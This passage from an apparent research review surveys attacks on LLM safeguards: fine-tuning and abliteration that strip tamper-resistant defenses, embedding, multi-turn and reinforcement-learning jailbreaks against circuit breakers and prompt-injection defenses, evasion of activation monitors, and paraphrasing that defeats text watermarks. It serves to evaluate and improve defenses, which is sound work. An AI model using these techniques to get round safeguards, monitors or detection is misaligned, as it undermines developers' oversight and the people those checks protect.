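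The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When L_TR was the negative of the attacker's own loss, which rewards the safeguard when the attacker does worse, the model learned to make the attacker's loss shoot up in the first few steps, but the loss was low again later in the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximizing entropy, which trains the attacked model to spread its probability as evenly as possible over the possible next tokens in hazardous text. This eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

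They tested the result with 28 fine-tuning attacks that differed in data, step size, optimizer and other settings. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. These are the biology results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the first version of the paper:

| Safeguard | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) | MMLU on other subjects, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
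| RMU | 31.2% | 57.7% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 24.0% | 31.3% | 54.9% |

On average, the attacks undid much of RMU's effect but little of TAR's. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by about 12 points, compared with less than two for RMU, and two of the 28 attacks still broke it. Both used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this weakness and suggested that future work could easily fix it.

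Another version of TAR, built to make refusals harder to remove, had much weaker results. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

### RepNoise and SEAM

Domenic Rosati and colleagues published RepNoise in 2024. It pushes the activations for harmful questions and answers toward random noise at every layer, without simulating an attacker. This is meant to remove the information an attacker would need to restore harmful behavior. Rosati's team reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that fine-tuning with large enough steps could break the safeguard.

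SEAM is meant to make a successful attack useless. Let g_harm be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful text, with one slope per weight, and g_benign the gradient of its loss on harmless text. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, SEAM minimizes

cos(g_harm, g_benign) − log(loss on harmful text) + λ × (loss on refusals).

The cosine is −1 when the two gradients point in opposite directions. In that case, a small fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful text makes it worse at harmless text, so an attacker who keeps fine-tuning should end up with a broken model. The middle term moves the model away from harmful text, and the last term trains it to refuse.

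### Small changes that reversed the published results

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and RepNoise, mostly within the designers' own threat models. The reruns of TAR described earlier, which changed only the order of the training examples, brought biology accuracy above 60%. RepNoise was also vulnerable to reordering. Its designers' code never shuffled the data, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled it, and at two of the designers' three step sizes, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard.

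Other changes were just as modest:

- **Training software.** Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with a widely used software library in place of the designers' own code. The attacks became more reliable against both safeguards.
- **Training schedule.** One attack on TAR had sometimes failed. It worked consistently once the size of the training steps rose more slowly at the start and shrank toward the end.
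- **Question format.** An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format. When the testers wrapped the same questions in the model's usual chat format and graded its written replies, it scored above 45%, without any fine-tuning.
- **Harmless data.** Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on its own retain set largely restored its biology score.

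The last result suggests that TAR, like RMU, had hidden knowledge instead of removing it.

Qi and colleagues also objected to the way the TAR paper averaged its results. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. Suppose those two attacks bring accuracy to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 25%. The average is

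(2 × 65 + 26 × 25) / 28 ≈ 27.9%,

which looks like near-total success, although an attacker would only have to choose LoRA.

TAR's designers, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, responded to some of these problems in October 2024. In *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"*, they reported finding contaminated data in one of their training sets and released a corrected model. At the designers' request, Qi and colleagues used the corrected model for most of their tests. It no longer had the weakness to chat format, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also made the model answer some harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. The designers later reduced their claim of resistance from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds.

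### Protection against the attackers in the training loop

Qi and colleagues examined the failed attacks to find out why TAR had stopped them. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that this changed the weights too much too suddenly and damaged the model, so fine-tuning could not restore its biology score. With a gentler start, the jump mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero.

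This is close to what happened with obfuscated gradients in image classifiers, where a safeguard disrupted the usual search for adversarial examples without removing them. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar early jump with the first loss they tried, and chose entropy partly to avoid it. The later tests suggest that the problem remained.

TAR resisted some attacks for far more than the 64 steps simulated in its training, so it protects against more than exact copies of the simulated attacks. But simulating longer attacks in training also made the resistance last longer. The developer has to choose those simulations before release, and an attacker can then use any data, method or length of training.

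In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found that fifteen safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them from 2025 or later, share the weakness of relying on narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some train the model to stay safe when its weights or activations change by up to a set amount. Others, including TAR, train against a short simulated attack. RepNoise scrambles the activations that, at release, carry harmful information, and SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Once the weights are public, an attacker can take the model outside the conditions the developer prepared for.

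### Training for longer

To test this account, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the safeguards to four models of seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each protected model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three step sizes. This made 72 attacks, and they took 21 measurements during each. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores replies from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for the harmful request.

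In all 72 cases, the model's harmfulness score was higher after fine-tuning than at release, by 0.372 on average. With the largest steps on Llama-3.1-8B, the six protected models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the unprotected model ended at 0.528.

Most protected models start with harmfulness near zero, so even a small increase makes them "more harmful than at release". The smallest of the 72 increases was only 0.022. In most runs, the safeguard eroded during the first pass through the data, with harmfulness rising over about the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model. Comparing the protected models with the unprotected one is therefore more informative than counting the 72 increases.

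One safeguard, VAA, did much better on Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any step size. But the protected model was much less capable even before any attack, scoring 0.425 on a set of general tests, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would have gained little from that model.

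Each run used a single random seed, and the six safeguards tested did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. Zloczower and colleagues also note that their attacks were limited to three passes, so they cannot tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer one.

### Searching for the best attack on 21 models

A fairer comparison gives every safeguard the same attackers and lets them search for good settings. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published safeguards, including TAR and circuit breakers.

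Hossain and colleagues used nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate a user who removes the safeguards by accident. Three fine-tune it on harmful data, one of them in several languages. Three use "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model to comply with requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The ninth changes the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings, for 7,560 trials in all. The researchers kept the setting that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its value before the attack.

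The cap on lost ability makes the test more realistic. Without it, the search sometimes selected models that complied with every request but could do very little. One Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack. For some models, tampering explains only part of that score. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any attack. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as damaging. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored 0.88 and 0.93 in shorter tests, so size did not seem to protect against tampering.

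Of the five protected versions, TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst StrongREJECT score from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also cut the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Answers in the wrong format caused 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers caused the rest. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies, so part of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model writing worse replies.

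Hossain and colleagues also applied seven safeguards to three base models themselves, using the designers' recommended settings. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and the harmful attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

### Attacks that involve no training

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM all assume the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, from May 2026, questions this assumption. A model usually learns a lot about harmful subjects in its original training, so an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing.

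The study tried two well-known ways to do this, neither of which requires fine-tuning. "Abliteration" finds a direction in the activations associated with refusal and edits the weights to remove it. "Prefilling" supplies the opening words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. The table shows the share of harmful requests from BeaverTails, a standard test set, that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered.

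| Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM offered little protection against abliteration. On HarmBench, another set of requests, its rate rose from 1% to 93%. SEAM is designed to make harmful training damage the model, but abliteration involves no training.

These rates favor the attacker because they count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it. A single version, chosen in advance using separate requests, still reached 58% against SEAM on BeaverTails. On HarmBench, one version reached only 8%, but five together reached 90%.

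The evidence on TAR is less clear. TAR did much better than SEAM on BeaverTails, but on HarmBench the paper gives 33% in one table and 77% in another for what it describes as the same search. The study also used its own version of TAR, trained with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of 64, so the designers' version might have done better or worse. Even without an attack, this TAR model answered 29% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the unprotected model. This fits the side effect Qi and colleagues noticed.

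TAR's designers had tested only fine-tuning attacks, so these results do not contradict their published figures. But the first version of their paper assumed an attacker with unrestricted access to the weights, and the May 2026 study argues that both of its attacks fall within the threat model for such safeguards. An attacker with the weights can sometimes avoid the obstacle altogether. The study also proposes adding abliteration to the attacks that the model trains against, which cuts the success of both methods by 10% to 20%. This may help, but it again prepares the model for attacks that the developer already knows about. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered hazardous text out of the original training data, aiming to leave nothing for an attacker to bring out.

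### Claimed steps and measured steps

How long a safeguard lasts depends heavily on who tests it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that designers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by people who did not build the safeguard, the longest one lasted was several hundred steps.

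This gap can arise even when designers are careful and honest. TAR's designers ran 28 attacks, added new ones when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions, and published the two that still worked. But fixing each weakness as it turns up produces a safeguard that resists the attacks its designers tried. Outsiders try other attacks, and one success is enough to break the safeguard.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much training an attack involves, because the attacker chooses how many examples each step processes. Some of the 1,000-step attacks on TAR used 64 examples per step, or 64,000 in total. The attacks by Zloczower and colleagues lasted 3,375 steps but used eight examples per step, or only 27,000 in total. A claim such as "resists 500 steps" therefore means little without the number of examples per step, their length and the range of step sizes.

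How much the safeguard adds to the model's resistance also matters. If a protected model becomes harmful after 400 steps, the safeguard has made that attack 20 times as long if an unprotected model takes 20 steps, but only a third longer if it takes 300. Zloczower and colleagues recommend attacking an unprotected copy in the same way and reporting both curves, including how well each model still works.

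### How much a higher cost is worth

A partial safeguard can still be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against weaker threats is still progress. Many people remove a safeguard by accident while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. They are not searching for the best of 40 settings, so a safeguard that fails against a determined attacker may still survive their fine-tuning. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, a safeguard called CRL reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change the average after malicious attacks.

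They also tried a weaker harmful attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two safeguards specifically against it. On Qwen3-8B, a safeguard called Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, the score without Booster was also 0.56, but Booster lowered it only to 0.41. The full-strength attack still raised the score to at least 0.82 in every configuration they tried. The weaker attack resembles what might happen on a company's own fine-tuning service, where the company can limit the amount of training and screen the data, so a safeguard that lasts for 64 steps could be useful there.

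Making a safeguard harder to remove helps less when a model's weights are published. Once one skilled person has removed it, they can publish the altered weights, and nobody else has to repeat the work. The added difficulty therefore helps mainly if it deters everyone who has both the skill and the wish to share the result, or if it delays them long enough to matter.

The safeguard also makes the model less capable for everyone who uses it. TAR's drop from 0.45 to 0.18 on MMLU-Pro would make the model a poor choice for most purposes, though TAR's designers called the loss a modest trade-off. If the developer has also released an unprotected version, or a competitor offers a similar model, honest users and attackers both have good reason to choose that one instead.

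A developer who publishes weights with such a safeguard should therefore also know what the model can do once someone removes it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents, as of July 2025, that the leading developers of open-weight models were testing this thoroughly.

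## Circuit breakers and other safeguards built on a model's activations

When a model stays on its owner's servers, attackers usually can't change its weights, so they look for inputs that get past its refusals. Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in June 2024, act on the activations the model computes while producing harmful text. They are meant to stop the model even after it has failed to refuse.

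### How circuit breakers change the activations

The method grew out of RMU, but instead of pushing activations on harmful text toward a random direction, it pushes them away from the direction they had before. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations on text x at a chosen layer, and h(x) the activations of the model in training. Then

rerouting loss = max( 0, cos( h(x), h₀(x) ) ) for harmful text x,

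retain loss = ‖ h(x) − h₀(x) ‖ for harmless text x.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the originals, where the rerouting loss reaches zero and the push stops. The retain loss does the same job as in RMU. At step t of T, the model minimizes

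α × (1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α × (t/2T) × retain loss,

where α is a constant. All the weight is on rerouting at the start, and the two terms count equally by the end.

If training works, a model that starts a harmful reply soon switches to gibberish or a refusal. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues kept only the replies from the harmful examples. When the requests are included, such a model tends to refuse, so training doesn't change the activations that produce harmful text.

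### Covering outputs instead of inputs

Developers who use adversarial training have to anticipate the attacker's inputs, and there are endless ways to write a jailbreak. Zou and colleagues argued that every successful jailbreak has to make the model produce harmful text, and that the activations behind that text do not depend on which attack led to it. If so, a developer needs examples of harmful outputs but not of the attacks that cause them. Zou and colleagues also noted that a language model writes its reply one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control at every step, while a safeguard can interrupt at any of them.

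Their results seemed to support this. The table shows the share of harmful requests from HarmBench that each model fulfilled. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model fulfills it. The input-embedding attack directly sets the numbers that represent the input words. The adversarially trained Mistral model was trained against GCG.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, refusal training | Mistral-7B, adversarial training | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, refusal training | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
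|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used in the training, but much worse against most other attacks. Circuit breakers also worked outside ordinary chat. In a model that reads images, they cut the success rate of attacks using deliberately altered pictures from 91.0% to 14.3%. When attackers forced an agent to begin its reply with a tool call, circuit breakers cut harmful actions from 82% to 14%. The side effects looked small, although the protected Llama model refused 6.2% of a sample of harmless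 requests, up from 2.2%.

In the same paper, Zou and colleagues trained a separate version of the safeguard on each of six categories of harm and tested every version on all six. Protection depended heavily on how close the test category was to the training text. This is a weakness in the argument, because the developer doesn't have to list attacks but does have to supply examples of every kind of harmful output, and the safeguard may protect poorly against any kind that is missing.

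### Latent adversarial training

A month later, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also worked on activations, but kept the search for weak points that had made adversarial training hold up for images. Split the network into a lower part f, which turns a request x into activations, and an upper part g, which turns activations into a reply. For each harmful request, a simulated attacker looks for the small change δ that minimizes

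loss( g( f(x) + δ ), harmful reply ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and the model then learns to minimize

loss( g( f(x) + δ ), refusal ).

The attacker never has to find words that would produce these activations, so the search takes far less computation than a search over text. On Llama-2-7B, the method used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than the adversarial training in the table above, and did as well or better on nearly every measure. On Llama-3-8B, combined with a similar method that alters input embeddings, it cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and prefilling's from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training on the same data had already cut these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so latent adversarial training accounts for only part of the gain. Sheshadri and colleagues also managed to jailbreak the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

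### Three changes to one attack

The low success rates for the attack on input embeddings stood out in the circuit-breaker results because that attack can change the embeddings by any amount. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler raised both rates to 100% with three changes to the original test. They used a different rule for updating the embeddings, because the original attack was very sensitive to its step size. They started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of filler characters, which the model had tended to keep repeating. They also checked 20 replies during each attack and counted the attack as a success if any of them was harmful.

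| Version of the attack | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New update rule and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, checking 20 replies | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the most informative, because those two changes required no extra computation and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune them. The last step gives the attacker 20 chances per request, so part of that rise comes from counting differently, though an attacker who wants one harmful answer can discard 19 useless ones.

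The improved attack broke ordinary models just as reliably. Schwinn and Geisler consider it relevant mainly to open-weight models. People who download a model can also attack it in other ways, including fine-tuning, which quickly undid circuit breakers in tests by O'Brien and colleagues.

### Half an hour with a human tester

People wrote the attacks on hosted models by hand. In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues reported giving experienced testers an ordinary chat window and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request independently. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer, and then GPT-4o, judged the reply harmful.

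All four safeguards were tested on Llama-3-8B. DERTA trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. Cygnet is a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations. In the automated column, a request counts as broken if any of six attacks worked on it.

| Safeguard | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers | Average minutes per human success |
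|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0% (designers' own tests) | 70.4% | 16.5 |

About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, while most earlier tests had allowed only one. The human results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that circuit breakers are "attack-agnostic", but they don't refute the narrower claim that circuit breakers resist single-turn attacks. Cygnet had looked safer than plain circuit breakers in automated tests, but people broke it more often.

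The latent adversarial training result is more surprising, because that method comes closest to what worked for images. One possible reason is that training only covers changes to the activations up to a limit, ε. Attacks on images were held to the same limit used in training. Nothing keeps a conversation within ε of the activations that the model trained on, so robustness within that limit may be weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks made by talking to it.

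Li and colleagues warn against treating the two columns as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. The human testers had several turns of conversation, some of the automated attacks had access to the model's weights, and human testing costs far more. More importantly, the testers were not asked to attack an unprotected Llama-3-8B, so nobody can tell from these figures how much any of the safeguards helped. One tester who had worked on both the unprotected model and the version with latent adversarial training thought the training made the model only "marginally more difficult to break".

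The testers also attacked RMU through a chat window. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and rewrote 43 WMDP biology questions as open-ended ones. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. They had no technical training in biosecurity and needed much more time than on HarmBench, 240 hours in all. This is the most direct evidence so far against the claim made for RMU about hosted models, though it comes from a small set of questions.

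### Twelve safeguards, four ways of attacking

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on twelve safeguards in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email or web page to make an AI agent act against its user. Only circuit breakers and RPO, which adds an optimized instruction to the prompt, are meant to stop jailbreaks.

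All the attacks follow the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and trying again. They differ in who or what does the proposing:

- Gradient attacks use the model's own slopes to choose replacement words. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable for language models and used them only on RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its successes and failures against the safeguard.
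- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- People compete for prizes. More than 500 took part in an online contest worth $20,000.

The table gives the best automated result for each safeguard. Where the safeguard protects an agent, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless marked otherwise.

| Kind of safeguard | Safeguard | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
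| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign (own model) | Search | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
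| | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON (on Llama 3.3 70B) | Search | 95% |

The original evaluations of most of these safeguards reported attack success rates near zero. Giving the attacker a full description of MELON raised the search's success rate against it from 76% to 95%.

For circuit breakers, the attacking model received the methods section of the original paper. Its score depended partly on the probability the protected model assigned to a harmful reply, which an ordinary chat user can't see. But Zou and colleagues had tested their defense against attackers with full access to the weights, and had set no limit on the attacker's budget. The attacks were also single prompts, not long conversations. This result therefore refutes even the narrow version of the circuit-breaker claim, which the human conversations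 did not refute. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had only fooled the automatic grader.

Their explanation fits circuit breakers less well. They place the method among safeguards that train against a fixed set of known attacks, and conclude that such training does not carry over to new ones. But Zou and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training on harmful replies, with no attacks in the examples. The experiment with six categories of harm suggests another explanation, that an attack can lead the model to harmful text through activations that the training examples did not cover. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

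The human contest did not include circuit breakers. In the 29 agent scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### What twelve out of twelve leaves open

Nasr and colleagues chose safeguards that covered a wide range of techniques and attacked each one with the methods they thought most likely to work. This is the right way to find out whether a particular safeguard can be broken, but the results don't give a general failure rate, and neither do those for the thirteen image defenses of 2020.

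Nasr and colleagues also deliberately left out "plan-then-execute" systems, which decide what an agent will do before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions can't change the plan. The attack would have been certain to fail against these systems in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers point out that such systems suit only a limited set of tasks, which is a fair reason to think they solve less of the problem. But the "twelve out of twelve" result still leaves out a design that would likely have survived.

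The figures also can't be used to rank the safeguards, because each was tested on its original designers' benchmark. PIGuard looks strongest among the detectors, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. The underlying model matters too. With no added safeguard, GPT-5 Mini fell to the search 75% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting lowered GPT-5 Mini's rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

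Most importantly, the researchers tested only whether each safeguard would hold, not how hard it was to break. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as is usual in security research. The 100% success rate against circuit breakers therefore means that a capable attacker can get through, but it doesn't measure how much longer that took than on the same model without them.

### Attacks that became harder

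There is better evidence on weaker attackers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a comparison of 13 attacks and five safeguards, found that circuit breakers significantly lower the success of most attacks without bringing it to zero. They measure a safeguard by the share of successful attacks that it removes:

(success without safeguard − success with safeguard) / success without safeguard.

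Zou and colleagues' figures for Llama-3-8B put this measure at 94% for GCG but only 60% for PAIR, which adjusts its wording to the model's replies. It can't be calculated for the reinforcement-learning attack or the human testers, because neither study reports results for the same attack on the unprotected model. If the reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded every time on that model, circuit breakers removed none of those successes, though they may have made each one slower to find.

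A company may find circuit breakers worth adding because they are quick to train, add no computation when the model runs, and stop many people who copy a published attack without changing it. But they are a poor reason to release a model that would be dangerous if used by someone willing to spend 15 minutes on each request.

A developer can also have a monitor read the activations without changing them, as the probes in the original paper did. Researchers have evaded such monitors too. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) averaged 46.2% success against a monitor whose previously reported attack success rate was 0% in some settings.

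## Testing text watermarks and AI-text detectors against rewriting

Circuit breakers and activation monitors can act only while a model is writing. Once someone has copied the text elsewhere, a company can only recognize it, by its watermark or with an AI-text detector. An attacker may only need to reword the text to evade either method, which takes no access to the original model.

### The green-list watermark

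John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known text watermark in January 2023. Before choosing each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red token by e^δ. The model can still choose a red token, but it chooses green ones more often than it would without the watermark.

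A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list, T the number of tokens in the text, and G the number that are green. The detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √( Tγ(1 − γ) ).

Someone who does not know the lists will use green tokens at a rate of about γ. The numerator is therefore the surplus of green tokens beyond the number expected, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count. If tokens are independent, human text should score near 0 and exceed 4 only about once in 30,000 texts.

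If γ = 0.5 and 140 of a text's 200 tokens (70%) are green, then z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7, well above a threshold of 4.

The signal is weaker when one token is much more likely than the others. Suppose a red token has a probability of 99%. With δ = 2, its probability falls only to about 93%, even if every alternative is green. Code and short factual answers contain many such tokens, so they are hard to watermark.

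### What rewording does to the score

Now suppose someone rewords the 200-token text and replaces 70% of its tokens at random. About half of the new tokens will be green by chance, while the old ones keep their 70% share. The green share becomes

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56.

That makes 112 green tokens and z ≈ 1.7, a score that about one human text in 22 would reach. Because z grows only with the square root of length, a text with this share of green tokens would need to be about 1,100 tokens long to reach z = 4.

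This calculation overstates how well the detector would perform. If the green list depends on the preceding token, a surviving token is certain to keep its color only when the token before it also survives. With replacements scattered at random, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the tokens meet this condition. The green share then falls to 51.8% and z to 0.5, and the detector would need more than 12,000 tokens. Real paraphrases tend to leave some phrases whole, so their effect should lie between these two cases. A variant called Unigram avoids the problem by using the same green list throughout, but a fixed list is easier for outsiders to work out.

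### How SynthID-Text differs

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. It changes how the next token is drawn from the model's scores, but not the scores themselves. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the method. At each step, SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and gives each a "g-value", computed from the key and the preceding tokens. It then picks the next token through a knockout tournament in which the higher g-value wins. The detector recomputes and averages the g-values of the tokens in a text.

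Suppose each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tournament is a single match between two different tokens. The winner has a g-value of 1 unless both tokens have 0, so the average g-value of the winner is 3/4, compared with 1/2 for text written without the key. If the model is nearly certain of the next token, both draws will usually produce that token, and the average stays close to 1/2. More rounds strengthen the signal.

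Unlike the green-list method, SynthID-Text can run in a mode that does not change the model's probabilities, at least for any single response, because the candidates come from the model's own distribution and the g-values are random. Repeated responses to the same prompt may still become more alike. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version on two open-weight models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and did not measurably lower the other's, but detection was near chance.

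This difference matters more for quality than for robustness. Both watermarks depend on which token follows which, and a paraphrase changes exactly that.

### One round of paraphrasing

Krishna, Song and colleagues built a model called DIPPER to measure how rewriting affects detection (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). They trained it on different English translations of the same novels, so it learned to rewrite whole paragraphs while keeping their meaning. It has separate settings for how much to change the words and their order.

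GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, generated 300-token texts, and each text was paraphrased once. The table shows the share of machine texts that each detector caught when set to flag 1% of human texts.

| Detector | Original text | Light paraphrase | Strongest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100.0% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's text classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
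| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

DetectGPT relies on a model's tendency to rate its own text as more probable than slightly altered versions of it. OpenAI trained its classifier on examples of human and machine writing, and GPTZero is a commercial tool. By an automatic measure, 94% of the strongest paraphrases were closer in meaning to the original than a typical pair of human paraphrases are to each other.

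The watermark held up best, and the other detectors caught less text even before any paraphrasing. DetectGPT caught only 1% of the unparaphrased answers written by the larger GPT-3.5, no better than its false-alarm rate. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### Searching a database of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not depend on exact wording. The company stores everything its model writes, and the detector searches this database for a close match to the text in question. With 15 million stored texts, and again with 1% false alarms, the search found 97.3% of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of the paraphrased Wikipedia-style passages. With one million stored texts, the rates were 98.3% and 90.0%, so a much larger database might do noticeably worse. The search also needs about 50 tokens to work well, and with 20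 it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

The method requires the company to keep its users' conversations, and it cannot cover open-weight models running on other people's computers. These problems are more serious than storage, which Krishna and colleagues estimated at five terabytes a month for ChatGPT, about as much as a portable hard disk holds.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, then made a simple change to the designers' own attack by repeatedly feeding DIPPER's output back into DIPPER. After five rounds of paraphrasing, the database search caught fewer than about 60% of the texts, down from 100%. The same attack cut detection of a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%. Many image defenses were also broken by simple changes to their designers' own attacks.

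Repeated rewriting lost some of the original content. People rated 70% of all the paraphrases highly for preserving content, but only 61% of those from the fifth round. An attacker could correct the worst errors by hand. An attacker who could also query the detector could keep whichever version scored lowest, and this selection cut detection of the watermark on a smaller model from 99.8% to 4.0%.

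### A limit on every detector, and how to get around it

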